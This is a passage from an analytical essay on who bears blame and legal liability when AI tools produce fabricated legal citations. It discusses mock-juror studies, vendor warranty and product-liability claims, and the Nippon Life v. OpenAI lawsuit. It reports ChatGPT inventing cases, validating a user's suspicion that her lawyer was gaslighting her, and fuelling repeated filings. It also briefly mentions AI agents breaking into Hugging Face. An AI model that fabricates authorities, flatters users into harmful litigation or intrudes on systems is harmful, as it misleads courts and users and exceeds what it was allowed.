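| Source hidden, repeated with new people | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source named | 7.42 | 7.30 |

The difference was significant only when the source was hidden. People who knew the source rated the lawyers' advice higher than people who didn't, but they didn't rate ChatGPT's advice any lower. So labeling text as a chatbot's may not make readers more careful. Another group, given no labels, could tell ChatGPT's advice from the lawyers' only slightly better than chance. If shown one of each, they would pick out the lawyer's about 59% of the time.

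Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was correct, so people may sometimes have been right to prefer ChatGPT's. But one of ChatGPT's published answers is worrying. The question mentions a "Road Traffic Offenses law", and ChatGPT repeats that name and explains what the law forbids, while the lawyer assumes the client means the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A pro se litigant could easily take ChatGPT's answer for the better informed one.

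### Whether a warned lawyer who doesn't check is reckless

The Boston students who ran out of time were close to reckless if they had the warning in mind when they decided not to check. Those who trusted ChatGPT's maths were not, because they heard the warning but didn't believe it. If lawyers are similar, some who file unchecked citations after a warning are like lawyer C, who knows the risk and takes it, while others are closer to lawyer D, who doesn't see it.

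This weakens the publicity argument, which is that careless lawyers must be reckless because warnings are widespread. The argument depends on warnings reaching lawyers, and the experiments show that even someone who has just read a warning may not be thinking of it or may not be convinced by it. Judges therefore have another reason to look for evidence about the particular lawyer.

The experiments are much weaker evidence that filing without checking is reasonable. A reasonable lawyer takes more care than an average person in a hurry, and a mistake can still be careless when half of a class makes it.

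None of the studies described here tested lawyers, and the only lawyers involved wrote the legal advice used in the study by Schneiders and colleagues. Lawyers may check more than the people tested, because they have a professional duty to read what they cite and much more to lose than a student in a laboratory. But they also handle citations every day, and that familiarity may make them check less. To find out, researchers could give lawyers a draft containing a fabricated citation, along with access to a legal database, and record who opens the cited cases within an hour. They could then immediately ask those who didn't whether they had thought about the risk, which would help to separate the reckless from the negligent.

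### The path model of blame

According to the psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues, people assigning blame first ask whether someone caused the harm, and then whether that person did it intentionally. If so, they consider the person's reasons. If not, they ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, turned this into a ranking. Someone who didn't cause the harm ranks 0. Someone who caused it unintentionally ranks 1, plus one for an obligation to prevent it and one for the capacity to prevent it. Someone who caused it intentionally ranks 4. The people who contribute to a fabricated citation would rank roughly as follows:

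| Contributor | Intentional? | Obligation to prevent it? | Capacity to prevent it? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A, who invents the cases | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | 4 |
| Lawyers B, C and D, who don't check | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Associate whose firm allows no time to check | No | Yes | Very little | 2 |
| Vendor with a database of real cases | No | Disputed | Yes | 2 or 3 |

This ranking fits the view that A is worse than D, and it somewhat reduces the blame on an associate in a moral crumple zone. But it ranks B, who suspects the cases are fake, level with D, who has no idea. The yes-or-no questions don't cover whether the person was aware of the risk, which is the subject of most of the argument about careless lawyers.

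In the experiment described below, the ranking predicted the order of blame much better than it predicted the amounts. People gave a higher-ranked party at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But two parties with identical answers got shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% under random shuffling. Awareness of risk could therefore still have a large effect on blame, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this.

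### Blaming the system, the developer and the user

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 people about AI systems that made harmful decisions. In one story, an AI system rejects a woman called Taylor for a programming job. In another, Taylor goes to hospital with symptoms of a heart attack, and an AI system classes her as non-critical. She waits eight hours and then either gets medication or dies.

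People blamed both the developer and the organisation using the system heavily. They blamed both more when the system gave Taylor's sex as the reason for its decision, and blame for the developer rose most. The patient's death added most to the blame for the hospital. Neither change had much effect on blame for the system itself, which depended mainly on whether people thought it made sense to blame a machine. Those who thought it did blamed the system about as much as they blamed the developer and the organisation.

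People blamed the hospital more if the patient died, even though it behaved identically in both versions of the second story. Thomas Nagel would have expected this. If luck shouldn't affect blame, as the comparison of lawyers F and G suggested, then people were making a mistake. The experiment doesn't show whether they were, because it measured how much people blamed the hospital, not how much blame it deserved. A judge should still expect to feel angrier about a fake citation that ended up in a ruling than about one the opponent caught within a day.

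The hospital's situation also differs from a lawyer's, because the AI system classified Taylor without anyone reviewing its decision. A chatbot can't file a brief, so the lawyer who files it has a chance to check it. People might therefore blame a lawyer more than they blamed the hospital, and the developer less, but Lima and colleagues didn't test a case where someone could have checked the output first.

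### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

In a November 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors to study an old legal problem, how to divide fault when one wrongdoer can't be sued. Each juror considered two of four incidents: a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Jurors first divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided it again without the system. Finally, they learned how their percentages would turn into money and divided the fault once more.

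Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. They blamed the AI more often for the leaked manuscript and the lost data, where the company had helped cause the harm, than for the other two accidents.

When they could no longer blame the AI, many jurors moved part of its share to the victim or the user. The researchers call this blame leakage, and found it in either 73% or 27% of the relevant answers. The range is wide because they used two definitions. Three jurors who started with the same division in the manuscript case show how these work:

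| | Victim | Company | User | AI system | Leak if the company should absorb the AI's whole share? | Leak if all shares should grow in proportion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | | |
| One juror later | 10% | 55% | 35% | | No | No |
| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | | Yes | No |
| A third | 25% | 30% | 45% | | Yes | Yes |

The 73% figure is based on the view that a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, so any part of the AI's 15% that goes to anyone other than the company counts as a leak. The 27% figure is based on treating the AI more like a bankrupt defendant, whose share the others take over in proportion to their own. The company had 40 of the 85 percentage points of fault that weren't the AI's, so its proportional share is about 47%. Under this standard, jurors count as leaking blame only if they gave the company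 less than that by more than a small tolerance. Both figures come from the same answers but are based on different views of what would be fair.

In a case involving a fabricated citation, the opponent would be the victim, the lawyer the user and the vendor the company. If jurors divided a $10,000 loss in the same ways, the vendor would owe $5,500, $4,700 or $3,000. The opponent would recover $9,000, $8,800 or $7,500, respectively, if the lawyer and vendor both paid in full.

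"Leakage" may be the wrong word for blame that moves to the lawyer. The lawyer could have looked up every case, so a juror might reasonably decide that the AI's share belonged to the lawyer from the start. Moving that share to an opponent who only received a bad brief is harder to defend. By the stricter definition, jurors moved blame to this victim in 13 of 95 answers, or about 14%.

Learning the financial consequences changed jurors' answers little. Some jurors heard about rules with a threshold, such as one under which a victim who is 50% at fault gets nothing. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had heard of no such rule. One juror cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to secure compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Judges who can sanction a lawyer only by finding bad faith may be similarly tempted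 to adjust the finding to get the result they want. The experiment suggests that most people resist this temptation, though volunteers judging an imaginary accident have less reason to care about the outcome.

The scenarios also treat the company that deploys an AI and the company that trains it as one party, so they give no guidance on how to divide blame between a tool vendor and a model developer.

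### Doctors who looked twice

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (March 2026), 282 mock jurors read about a doctor who missed a brain bleed on a scan that an AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The patient suffered permanent brain damage. Some jurors were told that the doctor read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and the others that the doctor read it both before and after. Nearly 75% of the first group thought the doctor had failed in the duty of care, against 53% of the second.

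The doctor reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, with the same consequences, so the jurors must have been responding to how the doctor reached it. A lawyer who researched the question independently, then used a chatbot and opened the cases it cited, might likewise get some credit even if they missed a misdescribed case. But more than half of the jurors still faulted the careful doctor, so taking these steps would not guarantee that a lawyer escaped blame.

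The comparison with lawyers has a serious weakness, because the doctor overruled an AI that was right, while a lawyer who cites a fake case has trusted one that was wrong. AJMC (2026), a healthcare journal, notes that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would protect a doctor when the AI also misses the problem.

The difference also affects how jurors would view a tool's error rate. In an earlier study by the same team, jurors judged radiologists more harshly if an AI had caught what they missed, but less harshly if they knew how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* A high error rate makes it more reasonable to overrule a tool and less reasonable to rely on it, so knowing the rate would probably make jurors harsher on a lawyer who filed the tool's citations unchecked.

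### The missing experiment

None of these blame studies used a fabricated citation. A better experiment would describe the same brief, with the same three fake cases, to every participant and vary three things independently. The lawyer could be like A, B, C or D. When the opponent complains, the lawyer could admit the error that day or blame a typing mistake. The vendor could have advertised the tool as hallucination-free or told users to verify everything. Combining these options gives 16 versions.

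Experiments need to vary these factors separately because they tend to occur together in real cases. A lawyer who knew the cases were fake is more likely to lie about them later, and one who believed a vendor's promise is less likely to have known. Unusual combinations can show how people assign blame. If people excuse a lawyer who *knew* the cases were fake because the vendor had overpromised, they can't be treating the promise as a reason for the lawyer's trust. They must be letting the vendor's fault reduce the lawyer's, as though the total amount of blame were fixed.

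The mock jurors' percentages had to total 100, so they can't show whether a worse vendor reduces the blame people assign to a lawyer in absolute terms. To detect that, researchers would have to ask people to rate each party's blame on separate scales with no fixed total, and only then ask them to divide the $10,000.

Another group would hear how the lawyer responded but not what the lawyer had known. If a false excuse increased blame only in this group, people would be using it as evidence of the lawyer's original state of mind. If it also increased blame among participants who had been told what the lawyer believed, they would be treating the lie as a second wrong, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Lnu*.

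The experiment would need to be large. Suppose 1,600 people read the 16 versions and say whether the lawyer deserves a suspension, and about half say yes. Comparing the 800 who read about an honest lawyer with the other 800 would reliably detect a difference of about seven percentage points. But testing whether a vendor's promise helps D more than C would mean comparing groups of 200, which could easily miss an effect smaller than about 20 points. The researchers should recruit both judges and lay people, because judges decide sanctions, while a jury would usually become involved only if someone sued the lawyer or the vendor.

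## Whether sellers of legal AI tools should be liable

Steven Howe had practised law for 40 years without being disciplined when he appealed against part of the sentence given to John Farris, a drug defendant whose defence was publicly funded. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, to get a first draft. Howe worked on the draft for six hours, then filed it without checking it properly. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

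In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the judges found three invented quotations but no fabricated cases. One quotation was attributed to the commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and the other two to real decisions, *Washington* and *Anthony*. Howe also misdescribed both decisions. He wrote that the court had reversed a sentence increase in *Washington*, when it had upheld the increase. In *Anthony* the court did set an increase aside, but for a reason unrelated to Farris's appeal.

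Howe admitted all this promptly. The court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Thomson Reuters wasn't a party to the case. In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) object that the company had marketed CoCounsel as reliable but faced no proceedings.

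The judges were dealing with the lawyer who had filed the briefs, and vendors do not file briefs. Anyone who wants a vendor to pay generally has to sue it, and each available claim faces a serious obstacle.

### False promises

To win a claim for misrepresentation, a lawyer must show that the vendor made a false statement of fact, that the lawyer justifiably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. For fraud, the vendor must also have known that the statement was false, or not cared whether it was true. For negligent misrepresentation, carelessness is enough.

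Howe would have trouble proving reliance. He told the judges that he was "not familiar" with CoCounsel, and their opinion mentions no promise he relied on. A lawyer who remembers the vendor's exact words has a better case, but the promise may be narrow. LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" promise covered only linked citations, so it would not have covered an invented quotation from a real, linked case.

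A sanctioned lawyer who sues the vendor must also argue that it was reasonable to trust the vendor, even though a judge has already found that the lawyer made no reasonable inquiry. This is less of a problem in a fraud case, since courts generally don't excuse a liar just because the victim should have checked. But fraud is hard to prove against a vendor that told its customers to check everything.

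Consumer-protection laws are often easier to use, since in many states a buyer doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager who died by suicide after allegedly becoming addicted to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let a consumer-protection claim proceed, partly because some of the company's chatbot characters carried labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman thinks these labels sound more like gameplay than like marketing a licensed service. A legal vendor's accuracy claims are much more clearly marketing. However, some states protect only people who buy for household use, so their laws would cover many pro se litigants but exclude law firms.

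Regulators can also act against misleading advertising, and they usually don't have to find a particular lawyer who relied on it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that state enforcement actions are already testing how far consumer-protection law applies to AI.

### What the contract takes back

A lawyer who pays for a tool can also sue for breach of warranty. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, a seller's factual claim about its goods becomes a warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain. The buyer doesn't have to show that the seller was dishonest or careless. For example, a seller that promised that every case its tool cites exists would breach that warranty if the tool cited even one fake case.

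Vendors' terms of service often disclaim any promise of accuracy. Austin Litle and colleagues argue that under section 2-316(1) of the Uniform Commercial Code, a disclaimer can't defeat an express warranty. That is true when a vendor promises real citations on page 3 of a contract and takes the promise back on page 20. But if the promise appears only in an advertisement and the contract states that it is the entire agreement, a judge might never consider the advertisement, because section 2-316(1) is subject to the rule that keeps earlier statements out of a complete written contract. An online subscription may also not count as a sale of goods, in which case the lawyer can't rely directly on the Code's warranty sections.

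Caps on damages may matter even more, because they leave the vendor's promise in place but limit what it owes for breaking it. The *Non-Product Defense Case Library* reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, a figure it attributes to the law firm Jones Walker. A large firm may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a solo practitioner probably has to accept the standard terms.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

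In a negligence claim, the lawyer must show that the vendor owed a duty of care, breached it and caused a loss that the law of negligence covers. Breach may be the easiest of these to show. Thomson Reuters owns a huge database of cases, and searching it for the quotations in Howe's brief would have exposed the two attributed to *Washington* and *Anthony*. A search of the guidelines would have exposed the other. Neither search would have revealed that Howe had misdescribed the decisions.

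Duty is harder to establish. According to The Texas Lawbook, American courts have almost always rejected claims of software malpractice since 1989. A lawyer would do better to accuse the vendor of ordinary negligence in designing the tool. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The negligence claim succeeded even though the court declined to extend product liability to social media, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* points out.

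Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* distinguishes liability for what an AI said from liability for what its designers permitted it to say. It calls liability for output "practically uninsurable", because every conversation is different. But omitting a quotation check is a design choice the vendor made once, so an insurer can assess it.

The biggest obstacle to holding sellers liable is the economic loss rule. Courts usually refuse to award damages in negligence or product liability for purely financial losses, because such losses can spread without limit and because buyers and sellers can deal with them by contract. A sanctioned lawyer has lost only money, unlike in *Garcia*, where a teenager died. The main exception is negligent misrepresentation, which compensates people who lose money by relying on bad information.

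A client might get around the rule if a bad brief kept him in prison longer, because he would have lost more than money. But he would have to prove that a good brief would have won, and the judges in *Farris* tried to prevent that kind of harm by ordering new briefs.

### Whether a research tool is a product

Product liability appeals to people who want vendors to pay, because it can be strict, meaning that a manufacturer can be liable even if it took all reasonable care. Lawfare explains that courts developed strict liability in the mid-20th century, when mass production had separated makers from buyers and hidden the manufacturing process from the public.

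This reasoning only partly fits AI tools. A lawyer can't see how CoCounsel produces an answer, just as a driver can't see how a factory made the brakes. But the lawyer can look up every case before filing, whereas the driver can't easily test the brakes before every trip.

The claim also requires a product. In *Garcia*, the judge treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge's reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

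Goldman thinks this distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is stronger for legal research tools than for the chatbot in *Garcia*. One can describe an age check without mentioning anything the chatbot said, but a lawyer's whole complaint about a research tool is that what it wrote was false. The best answer is that the existence of a case is a fact that a computer can look up, not an idea or an opinion. A tool that skips the lookup therefore has a defect that one can describe without judging any legal argument. That answer doesn't work when a tool misdescribes a case, because someone has to decide what the case means.

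Lawyers also disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) treats the ruling as a decision that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq describes the question as still open. The judge decided only whether the claims could go ahead, and the parties later settled, so no court will test the reasoning in that case. Other courts may well disagree with it. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds courts particularly reluctant to treat standalone software as a product when it provides information or advice, as legal research tools do.

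Austin Litle and colleagues rely on *Garcia* and on older cases about the flight chart maker Jeppesen. Courts held that the charts were products because the company mass-produced them for pilots to rely on. But in 1991 the Ninth Circuit refused to treat an encyclopedia of mushrooms as a product, although two readers who trusted it had needed liver transplants. The court compared charts to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one. A tool that confirms whether a case exists seems more like a chart, while one that writes a legal argument seems more like the encyclopedia.

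### Defects and warnings

Even if a research tool is a product, the lawyer still has to show that it was defective. A made-up quotation isn't a manufacturing defect in the usual sense, because the model worked as designed. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* criticises the modern approach, which treats a malfunction as a departure from the manufacturer's intended design, and argues for reviving an older test based on what consumers expect.

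Under a consumer-expectations test, the vendor's marketing would matter a lot, because a lawyer who has read that a tool is "hallucination-free" expects no fake citations, while one who has read "trust but verify" expects a few. Vendors that made the boldest claims might therefore be liable when more cautious ones were not, even if their tools made the same errors.

Vendors can also be liable for an inadequate warning. Austin Litle and colleagues argue that a vendor that knows its tool's hallucination rate and still markets the tool as reliable hasn't given an adequate warning. That is plausible if the warning was in small print beneath a prominent claim of reliability. But a lawyer who sues must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. The judge in *Garcia* provisionally accepted the mother's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the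 dangers. A lawyer who ignored one warning will find it harder to persuade a court that a blunter one would have worked, particularly since warnings often did little to change behaviour in experiments. Stating an actual error rate, such as "one answer in six contains a false statement", might work better than reminding lawyers to be careful.

### The lawyer who didn't check

Vendors can also argue that the lawyer caused the loss by filing the brief. A sufficiently extraordinary later act by someone else can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability. But a lawyer's failure to check citations is hardly extraordinary. Vendors expect it from some of their customers, which is why they tell customers to verify citations.

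Austin Litle and colleagues would therefore treat the failure as comparative fault, following *Daly*, a 1978 California decision that lets courts reduce, rather than deny, a careless user's damages in a product case. They also expect vendors to borrow a defence from drug companies, which can usually satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. They argue that this defence fails if the vendor's marketing led the lawyer to underestimate the risk.

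Comparative fault seems right in principle. The lawyer owes a duty to the court, so the court can sanction the lawyer whatever the vendor did. But the vendor may still owe its own customer a duty, because a lawyer's failure to check citations doesn't fix a defect in the tool.

The lawyer's share should usually be large, though. The judges in *Farris* warned that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Litigator Tracker's *AI Vendor Assessment* describes the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on AI as permitting less checking when a tool is made for legal work and the lawyer has experience with it, so a lawyer who has checked hundreds of answers from one tool and found no fakes could argue for a smaller share. Howe couldn't argue this, because he was new to CoCounsel.

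### Strict liability for generative design

Austin Litle and colleagues want courts to adopt an "Architectural Defect Doctrine." A vendor would be strictly liable for choosing a generative model, whose output is partly random, for high-stakes legal research if a feasible alternative that never fabricates exists. They predict a verdict on facts like those in *Farris* within five years.

Whether an AI drafting tool is defective depends largely on what counts as an alternative. An ordinary case search engine never returns a made-up case, but it doesn't draft anything. If it counts, every AI drafting tool is defective, which is like calling motorcycles defective because cars are safer. If the alternative has to do the same job, the obvious candidate is a drafting tool that checks every case and quotation against a database before showing them to the lawyer. Such a tool could come close to zero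 fabrication, but it would still misdescribe cases, as Howe's briefs did twice.

The other worry is that strict liability would drive useful tools off the market. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* points out that many innovative technologies, including rocket launches and social media, developed under limited liability, but this doesn't show that they would have failed without it. The effect on legal tools depends on which errors vendors have to pay for.

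In the earlier example, a tool costs $50 per brief and saves $1,000 of a lawyer's time, and reading all the cited cases costs $500. A brief with a bad citation costs other people $10,000. Suppose also that nine in ten lawyers read the cases and catch every error.

If the vendor is liable only for fabricated cases, it can spend $2 a brief on a lookup that leaves one citation in 1,000 fake. The remaining unchecked fakes would cost it about $20 a brief on average. Passing on both costs would raise the price from $50 to $72 a brief, and few lawyers would give up the tool because of that increase.

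If the vendor must also pay for misdescribed cases, which occur in one citation in 50, the average loss is about $330 a brief. That raises the price to $380, and lawyers who read the cases gain only $120 a brief instead of $450, because they are paying for other lawyers' carelessness. If they stop using the tool, only careless lawyers remain, and the loss rises to about $3,300 a brief. Nobody would then buy the tool, because its price would exceed the $1,000 it saves.

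Comparative fault prevents this. If the vendor bears only 20% of the loss from misdescribed cases, the price rises by about $66 and careful lawyers still gain nearly $400. So the proposal works only with comparative fault. The argument for strict liability is good for fakes that a lookup or text search would catch, but much weaker for errors that someone can find only by reading the case.

### Vendors' promises as an excuse

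So far lawyers have mostly used vendors' promises to defend themselves, with little success. The lawyer who relied on LexisNexis's promise told the court about the platform's reputation and its "explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court fined him $3,500 and, according to LLRX, ordered him to inform the bar.

Using a vendor's checking tool may not help either. National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025) describes a lawyer who used Grammarly, ProWritingAid and Lexis's cite-checking tool on a brief written with AI. All nine case citations were wrong. Judge Amit Mehta found that the lawyer had acted recklessly and ordered payment of the opponent's fees and costs. This lawyer seems a bit like lawyer E, who checked with another AI tool, but opening any one of the nine cases would have revealed a problem.

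A vendor's promise is still relevant to blame. It is evidence that a lawyer believed the citations were sound, and so was more like lawyer D, who didn't see the risk, than lawyer C, who saw it and took it. But it doesn't show that anyone read the cases. If a promise were a complete excuse, a vendor could protect all its customers from sanctions just by advertising boldly, and their opponents would have to pay the resulting costs.

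Vendors agree that the lawyer is responsible. Smyth (2026), the general counsel of LexisNexis, writes in *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?* that a lawyer who submits a hallucinated citation fails both the client and the court. Smyth thinks a tool should be judged by whether a lawyer can "trace, verify, and stand behind the output in open court". Smyth also argues that legal tools connected to proper databases differ from general chatbots, and that the important question is which AI "can be trusted in a courtroom".

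Both points can be true. But if lawyers pay a vendor extra because its tool is more trustworthy, the vendor should at least have to pay when the tool cites a case that isn't in the vendor's own database.

### Who pays a $10,000 sanction

Suppose D pays $1,200 a year for a tool, and the vendor's contract promises that every case the tool cites is real. D files a brief citing three nonexistent cases that the tool supplied, and a judge orders D to pay $10,000.

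Who receives the money from a sanction matters. In *Noland*, the 2025 California appeal, all $10,000 went to the court, while in *Lacey* the opponent received part of the money. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) reports that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief in *Noland* were fabricated, although the lawyer had run his ChatGPT drafts through other AI tools to check for errors.

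Say that D owes a $4,000 fine to the court and $6,000 for the opponent's legal fees. D sues the vendor, and the jury puts 60% of the fault on D and 40% on the vendor. Leaving the fine aside, D might recover the following:

| Claim | Subscription ($1,200) | Opponent's fees ($6,000) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Yes | Up to $6,000 | Proving that the vendor knew the promise was false or didn't care |
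| Negligent misrepresentation | Possibly | About $2,400 | Showing that it was reasonable to rely on the promise |
| Consumer protection | Probably | Possibly | The law may not cover business customers |
| Breach of warranty | At least part | Up to $6,000 | A cap on damages, and D could have avoided the loss by checking |
| Negligence | No | $2,400 at most | The economic loss rule |
| Product liability | No | $2,400 at most | The economic loss rule, and whether the tool is a product |

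Warranty looks like D's best claim, because the promise is in the contract and D doesn't have to prove fault. But if the contract caps damages at a year's subscription, D gets at most $1,200 in total.

D should be able to recover some of the $6,000 from the vendor. That money compensates the opponent, who has already been paid and is unaffected if the vendor reimburses D. Making the vendor pay part of it gives the vendor a reason to add a lookup for cited authorities.

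The $4,000 fine is different because it is meant to make D check next time. If the vendor repays it, D has no more reason to check than before. Courts would probably refuse to shift the fine to the vendor for that reason. They should refuse, because the fine punishes D's own failure to open the cases, and the vendor's fault doesn't reduce that failure. If the vendor also deserves a penalty, a regulator can impose a separate one.

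The argument is weaker for a lawyer who did nothing wrong. Under a rule as strict as Florida's, a judge could fine E even though E checked carefully. E would learn nothing from the fine, and if the vendor had promised that its checker catches every nonexistent case, E could fairly claim the full amount from the vendor. It would be better still if the judge didn't fine E.

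## Whether model developers should be liable, and what legislators propose

Lawyer D's best claim against the vendor was that it had promised real cases in the contract. An ordinary chatbot comes with no such promise. Companies like OpenAI train general models, which people use for recipes and computer code as well as lawsuits, and warn users that the models make mistakes.

If a vendor builds a research tool for lawyers on OpenAI's model, the two companies can agree in advance who pays for errors, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the split between them as mainly a matter of contract law. That approach doesn't help someone who uses ChatGPT directly, because they get OpenAI's standard terms and can't negotiate them.

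Model developers also have different users from vendors of legal tools. Vendors sell mostly to lawyers, who have a duty to read what they cite and can lose their licences. Many people who ask a chatbot legal questions have no lawyer. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of pro se filings. A pro se litigant can look up whether a case exists, if they know they need to, but may not be able to tell whether it supports their argument. Developers therefore often can't argue, as vendors can, that a trained professional should have caught the error.

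### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

In 2022 Graciela Dela Torre sued her employer's disability insurer, Nippon, for ending her benefits. They settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so she couldn't bring it again.

A year later she asked her lawyer to challenge the settlement, and he told her it was too late. The following account comes from the complaint that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) filed against OpenAI. Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She fired him and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. The judge refused in February 2025, because her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit, against two other companies. Nippon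 lists nearly 90 filings across the two cases and alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of them.

One of these, from April 2025, cites *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina that refused to send a benefits dispute to arbitration. No case has that name and citation. The pages she cited belong to Tennessee cases about overtime pay and job discrimination. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, it produced a summary with the same volume, page and year.

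Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4, 2026, and made three claims:

- OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement (tortious interference with a contract).
- It helped her to use court filings for harassment and revenge (abuse of process).
- It practised law in Illinois without a licence.

Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order permanently barring OpenAI from practising law in the state.

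Very little of the $300,000 has to do with the fake case. If the sum were spread evenly over the filings, the one that cites *Carr* would account for about $3,400, and Nippon would have had to answer that filing even if the case had been real. An automatic citation check would have removed *Carr* but left Nippon with nearly all of its costs. Those costs arose because a chatbot allegedly encouraged a hopeless claim and made it easy to file a great many papers.

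### Whose knowledge counts

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes its description of ChatGPT as "a helpful tool and research aid", and its point that users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. Its answer to the first two claims goes roughly like this:

1. Inducing a breach of contract, or helping someone to abuse the courts, requires knowledge and intent.
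2. ChatGPT predicts likely words, so it "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent".
3. So the claims fail.

Nippon replies that it sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argues that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon has also pointed to OpenAI's account of the AI agents that broke into the Hugging Face platform in 2026, in which the company described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and taking deliberate steps to reach it.

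Nippon is right that the third step doesn't follow from the second, because a company can intend something that its product can't. But Nippon still has to show what OpenAI knew. The Hugging Face report is little help here, because it concerns whether an AI system can pursue a goal, not whether anyone at OpenAI had heard of Dela Torre's settlement. OpenAI's staff don't learn what is in a conversation just because software scans and stores it. Nippon's other evidence of intent is that OpenAI designs ChatGPT to keep people engaged, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted users to break their contracts.

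OpenAI knew in general that its models make up cases and that people file them in court. With so many users, it could be practically certain that someone would file a fake case this month. Carmakers are equally certain that someone will die in one of their cars this month, but we don't say that they intend the death. We ask whether the car was reasonably safe. In a negligence case, a court would ask the same about ChatGPT and wouldn't have to settle what a language model can know. Nippon's complaint doesn't include a negligence claim, perhaps because the economic loss rule would probably block it.

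Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting the benefit of two incompatible claims, that ChatGPT is useful for legal work and that it merely predicts words. These claims aren't really incompatible, because a tool can help litigants without understanding the law, as a legal textbook does. But OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT doesn't use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill". OpenAI says ChatGPT advances access to justice, and it is hard to see how it could if its answers showed no legal skill.

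The case was still pending when Kalish wrote in October 2026.

### Legal advice without a licence

The third claim doesn't depend on intent in the same way. Illinois courts define the practice of law to include preparing court papers and, in general, all advice to clients. Kalish thinks a friend who did for Dela Torre what ChatGPT did would plainly have broken the law, since people may represent themselves but need a license to represent others.

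The statute forbids a "person" to practise law without a licence, and ChatGPT isn't a person. In *ChatGPT on trial*, Curtis-Ives (2026) considers the core legal question to be whether Nippon can get around this problem by naming OpenAI as the defendant. Illinois also has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls it the obvious fit, but Nippon didn't use it. OpenAI replies that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so.

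Nippon also points out that OpenAI amended its terms on October 29, 2025 to forbid using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Nippon takes this as proof that OpenAI had known about such use and allowed it. The inference is fair up to a point, but companies will be slower to tighten their rules if every improvement counts as an admission. The amendment is also a weak safeguard, because a ban in the terms doesn't by itself stop the model from drafting a motion.

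Licensing rules are a poor remedy for fake citations. In an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court saw them as protection against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". They exist mainly to protect clients, but Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent. A ban on unlicensed advice also covers good advice. If the court granted the order Nippon wants, someone in Illinois who asks a chatbot how long they have to answer an eviction notice might get no answer, although the correct one is easy to look up.

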